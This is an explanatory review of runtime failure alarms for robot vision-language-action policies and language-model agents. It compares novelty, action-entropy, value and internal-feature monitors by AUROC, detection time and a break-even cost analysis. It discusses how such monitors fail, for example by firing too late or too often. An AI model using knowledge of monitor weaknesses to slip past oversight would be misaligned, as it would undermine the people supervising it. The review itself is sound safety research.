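Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this alarm with others on 600 simulated runs across six tasks; half of the runs failed. Some of the other alarms detected unfamiliar camera images or a wide spread in the VLA's proposed actions. SAFE is a classifier trained on the VLA's activations in both successful and failed runs. Robometer, a much larger model, estimates progress and success from robot videos. The table shows the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones and failed moments from normal ones. For the last column, the researchers trained the alarms on three tasks and tested them on the other three.

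| What the alarm uses | Runs | Moments | Runs, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Spread of proposed actions | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| SAFE's failure estimate | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Progress estimate from the VLA | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Robometer's progress estimate | 0.92 | 0.83 | Not tested |
| Robometer's success estimate | 0.51 | 0.41 | Not tested |

The SAFE figures are for its simpler version, and the Robometer figures were measured after further training on these tasks. Although the progress estimate didn't learn from any failures, it did nearly as well as SAFE on whole runs. It also worked well on new tasks, where the detector of unfamiliar images did much worse, presumably because every image from a new task looks unfamiliar.

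Robometer's success estimate was no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence against value signals. A correct estimate of the chance of eventual success would be a value function with a reward of 1 for success. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe Robometer's estimate as mainly a signal for the end of a task, and a signal that stays low until the task is done gives little information about whether the robot will succeed.

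The clock in the progress alarm also makes its results on whole runs hard to interpret. Suppose the estimate is always 0.5, successful runs take about 100 steps, and failed runs continue until a limit of 200. A successful run's score then peaks at 0.5 − (1 − 1) = 0.5, and a failed run's score peaks at 0.5 − (1 − 2) = 1.5. The score would separate the two groups perfectly because of the clock alone. The estimate clearly matters, since the same method had an AUROC of 0.93 with the VLA's activations and between 0.61 and 0.88 with those of three other models. But a comparison with a constant estimate would show how much the real estimate adds to the clock.

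Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found that this problem can be severe. All 262 failures in their simulated tests ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1. An alarm that counted the time since the robot's arm last moved substantially had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when they considered just an early part of each run.

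Detection times give a better idea of how useful the alarms would be. Bhardwaj and colleagues set thresholds so that 5% of successful runs would trigger a false alarm. Halfway through a run, the progress alarm had caught 19% of the failures, the two versions of SAFE 8% and 37%, and Robometer's progress estimate 34%. By the end, they had caught between 64% and 77%.

On a real robot arm, the progress alarm's results varied widely between tasks. Its AUROC for single moments was 0.92 when the arm moved an open bag of candy and 0.87 when it stacked blocks, but only 0.26 when it poured coffee beans. Spilled beans take up little of the camera image, and a spill can happen by chance even when the arm moves normally. But when the researchers trained the alarm without the coffee bean task, its AUROC on that task was 0.84. With only 20 runs per task, both figures are weak evidence of how well the alarm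 would work on coffee beans.

### Unfamiliar images, uncertain actions and predicted outcomes

Alarms that don't use value estimates face many of the same difficulties. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combined two signals that need no examples of failure. One signal comes from a small network trained to imitate a fixed random network on images from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar images, and the size of the difference serves as a novelty score.

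The other signal is the entropy of many actions sampled from the policy, which measures how scattered they are. Römer and colleagues used entropy instead of variance because it stays low if the actions form a few tight clusters. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may propose both routes, which gives a large variance even though each route is fine.

Their alarm goes off only if both signals exceed their thresholds over a short period. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and changed some of the objects and starting positions. On average, the alarm caught 91% of failures and went off 30% of the way through the maximum run length. It also interrupted 35% of successful runs. When they let either signal trigger it, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes, because an unfamiliar scene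 or an uncertain action is often harmless by itself.

The thresholds that gave these results varied over the course of a run and did not guarantee a limit on false alarms. A version based on conformal prediction was designed to guarantee one, with a target rate between 1% and 10%. It flagged 16% of successful runs, probably because many of them involved changed conditions that its calibration runs did not cover. It also missed 28% of the failures.

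*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains an alarm on both successful and failed runs. The target is 0 throughout a successful run. In a failed run, it rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. The alarm resembles a safety critic, though its target is not a probability. One part scores the current camera image, much as V scores a state. The other predicts the result of the proposed actions and scores that result, much as Q scores an action.

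The table compares these parts with other alarms for two VLAs on ten simulated tasks. Accuracy means balanced accuracy. Detection time is a fraction of the run, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Alarm | Accuracy, OpenVLA | Detection time, OpenVLA | Accuracy, π₀ | Detection time, π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar images and uncertain actions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
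| SAFE, simpler version | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| ReAP, current image only | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| ReAP, predicted result only | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| ReAP, either part | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

With OpenVLA, ReAP detected failures much earlier than the other alarms. With π₀, which succeeded more often, a detector of unfamiliar images did about as well as ReAP. Predicting the result of the proposed actions could in principle warn of a sudden mistake before the robot makes it, but in these tests it was hardly better than judging the current image. Römer and colleagues' method was the most accurate with OpenVLA but also the slowest, so the choice of alarm depends on how much an early warning matters.

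Internal features can also indicate what has gone wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke a VLA's activations down into features and named those that reliably matched a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl". If the feature for closing the gripper activates but the one for being near the bowl does not, their monitor can report that the robot is about to close its gripper too early, which an overseer could not learn from a low value estimate.

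On one VLA, an alarm based on the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and half as many false alarms as one based on the full activations, which had an AUROC of 0.988. However, the researchers took its training examples of danger from the estimated onset of each failure onward and left out the earlier part of the run, because the robot may still have been doing everything right. The alarm therefore learned to recognise a failure in progress, and its high AUROC is not evidence that it can predict one.

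### Value networks in language models

Developers have also often trained language models with PPO. The critic is usually called a value network here. For a maths problem, it estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer, given a partly written solution.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested value networks' estimates in *VinePPO*. They had the model complete a partial solution many times and counted how often it succeeded. The estimates were often far from these frequencies, and the networks barely outperformed guessing when comparing alternative next steps. An alarm would need this ability, because it should go off when the model takes a step that ruins the solution.

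Their own method estimates value from the completions themselves instead of using a value network. If six of nine completions from some point are correct, the estimated value there is 0.67. This estimate is right on average but noisy. When the true chance of success is 50%, estimates from nine completions have a standard deviation of 0.17, so a drop from 0.67 to 0.44 could easily be due to chance.

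The method suits training better than oversight. Checking a 20-step solution with nine completions per step requires 180 completions, and judging them requires knowing the right answer. Developers know the answers to their training problems, but a user with a new question does not. An agent that sends emails or changes files also cannot try nine continuations from each step and then undo them.

Some language models have no value network to monitor. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that removes the need for one by comparing each answer's score with the average score of several answers to the same question. Overseers of these models must use other signals, such as the uncertainty measures in *Last Step Matters*, which gave only weak early warnings on long tasks.

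### From prediction to prevention

Even an accurate alarm prevents harm only if someone can respond to it usefully. Vasudev and colleagues (2026) examined this for language-model agents in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*. According to a summary by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, they found that interventions can rescue agents that would have failed but also disrupt agents that would have succeeded.

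Interventions triggered by an alarm can ruin as many runs as they rescue. Suppose an agent fails on 20% of its tasks, and an alarm catches 80% of these failures and goes off on 10% of the successes. An intervention rescues a quarter of the failing runs it interrupts and ruins half of those that would have succeeded. The rescues add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 4% to the success rate, and the disruptions subtract 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4%. If the agent improves until it fails on only 10% of tasks, the same alarm lowers its success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

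*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) had language-model agents try different actions from the same point in a task. According to Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, it found that more accurate risk estimates do not necessarily lead to better decisions about when to intervene. A risk estimate predicts what will happen if the agent carries on, but the overseer also needs to know what will happen after an intervention.

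Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both for simulated robot arms controlled by two VLAs. They saved the full simulation state every eight or ten steps and restarted from each saved state several times, running 128,340 continuations in total. The robot either continued directly or first performed a fixed recovery routine of pausing, putting down anything it was holding and drawing back its arm. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

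One of the VLAs failed 66 times on a set of deliberately altered tasks. In 52 of these failures, the robot could not have recovered by simply continuing from any saved moment. A value estimate is meant to predict the chance that continuing will succeed, so even a perfect estimate would usually have been low from the start, with no later drop to detect. In the other 14 failures, the median last recoverable moment was step 44 of 220. It typically came seven steps after the robot first tried to grasp something and, when the robot later dropped an object, 34 steps before the drop, so a person watching might have seen nothing wrong at that point.

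With the recovery routine, 33 of the 66 failures had a recoverable moment, and the median step of the last such moment moved to 64. A low value under the robot's own policy therefore did not mean that the situation was hopeless. But for the other VLA, the number of recoverable failures was the same whether the robot used the routine or continued with its own policy. When the researchers added noise to the first VLA's movements to make it fail more often, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in another.

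Most alarms came too late. The alarm that counted the time since the arm last moved substantially went off at step 133 on average. When the only option was to continue, each monitor went off after the last recoverable moment in more than half of the cases where the researchers could compare the two times. An alarm at a random time would also have been late in about 73% of the first VLA's recoverable failures, so much of the lateness is due to how early the chance to recover disappeared.

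The researchers also calculated whether it pays to stop the robot and start again. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. An alarm breaks even at a false alarm rate of

p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail. Stopping a failing run at the very beginning saves 220 steps, or about 0.23 resets. Interrupting a good run costs about 1.24, because the robot needs a reset and another attempt. The first VLA failed in 13.7% of runs, so even a perfect detector of failures could interrupt only about 3% of the good runs before it did more harm than good.

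The movement-based alarm caught 88% of failures, but so late that it saved only 0.08 resets per failure. To break even, it could interrupt at most 1.0% of the good runs, but it interrupted 7.25%. Using it raised the cost of a completed task by 28% compared with never intervening. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test runs.

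Standard measures would not have revealed the problem. Five such measures, based on accuracy and timing, favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost calculation did not favour them over doing nothing in any of 15. None of these monitors used a value estimate, but the break-even formula applies to any alarm. Alarms are worth more when failures are common. A monitor based on internal features reduced costs slightly in one test where the robot failed 34% of the time.

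These calculations apply to failures that only waste time. Suppose each failure also breaks something, with damage equivalent to ten resets, and the movement-based alarm comes early enough to prevent a fifth of the breakages. The average saving per failure then rises from 0.08 to 2.08 resets. The loss from a false alarm also rises, to about 2.8 resets, because the new attempt may itself break something. The alarm now breaks even if it interrupts about 12% of good runs, so it would be worth using at its actual rate of 7.25%.
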